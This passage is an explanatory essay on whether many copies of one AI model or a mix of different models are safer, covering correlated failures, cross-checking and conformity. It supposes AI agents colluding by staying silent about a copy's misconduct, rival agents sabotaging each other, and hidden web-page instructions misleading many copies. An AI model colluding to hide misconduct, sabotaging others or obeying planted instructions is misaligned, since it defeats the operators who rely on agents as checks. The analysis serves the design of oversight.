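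Copies of one model can already have conflicting goals. A buyer and a seller might each use an instance of the same model to negotiate the price of a house. The two instances are equally intelligent, but one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. They could be opponents even if both had the same instruction, "get the best deal for your client". Deutsch's universal explainers could be opponents in the same way.

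### Failing together and failing separately

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The agents might fail independently, or they might be perfect copies in identical situations, in which case either all of them fail or none do.

| | Perfect copies | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1% | 99.996% |
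| Chance that all fail | 1% | practically zero |

Whether copies or independent agents are safer depends on the harm. If the agents control parts of a power grid that can cope with ten failures but not with 1,000, independent agents are much safer. If a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, such as one agent publishing instructions for a dangerous weapon, copies are safer. Real populations lie between the two columns, because sampling and memory make copies differ, and different models share some errors.

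An attacker gains more from a population of copies than from a population of different models. A hidden instruction on a web page that misleads one copy will probably mislead many of the others that read it. But a developer who finds the flaw can correct every copy with one update, whereas different models might each need a separate correction.

Copies may also find it easier to cooperate, because each can predict what the others will do. Suppose two agents would both gain by keeping an agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other kept it. Strangers have a reason to break the agreement, but an agent that knows its partner is an exact copy in the same position can expect the partner to make the same choice, and so can expect to do better by keeping it. This is useful when copies share out deliveries in a warehouse, but dangerous when the operator relies on one copy to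 report another's misconduct, since both might choose to stay silent without exchanging a message.

Different models are less likely to make the same choice for the same reasons, so they are more promising as checks on each other. But they may also have incompatible goals, and rival agents could sabotage each other or cut corners to win. One dominant system would avoid fights between rivals, but if its goals were wrong, no other system would be strong enough to stop it.

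Agents that run on different models can still conform to each other, which makes them less effective as checks. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents in mixed teams adopted their peers' most common answer about as often as agents in teams of copies did. An operator who wants an independent second opinion should therefore have each model commit to an answer before it sees the others'.
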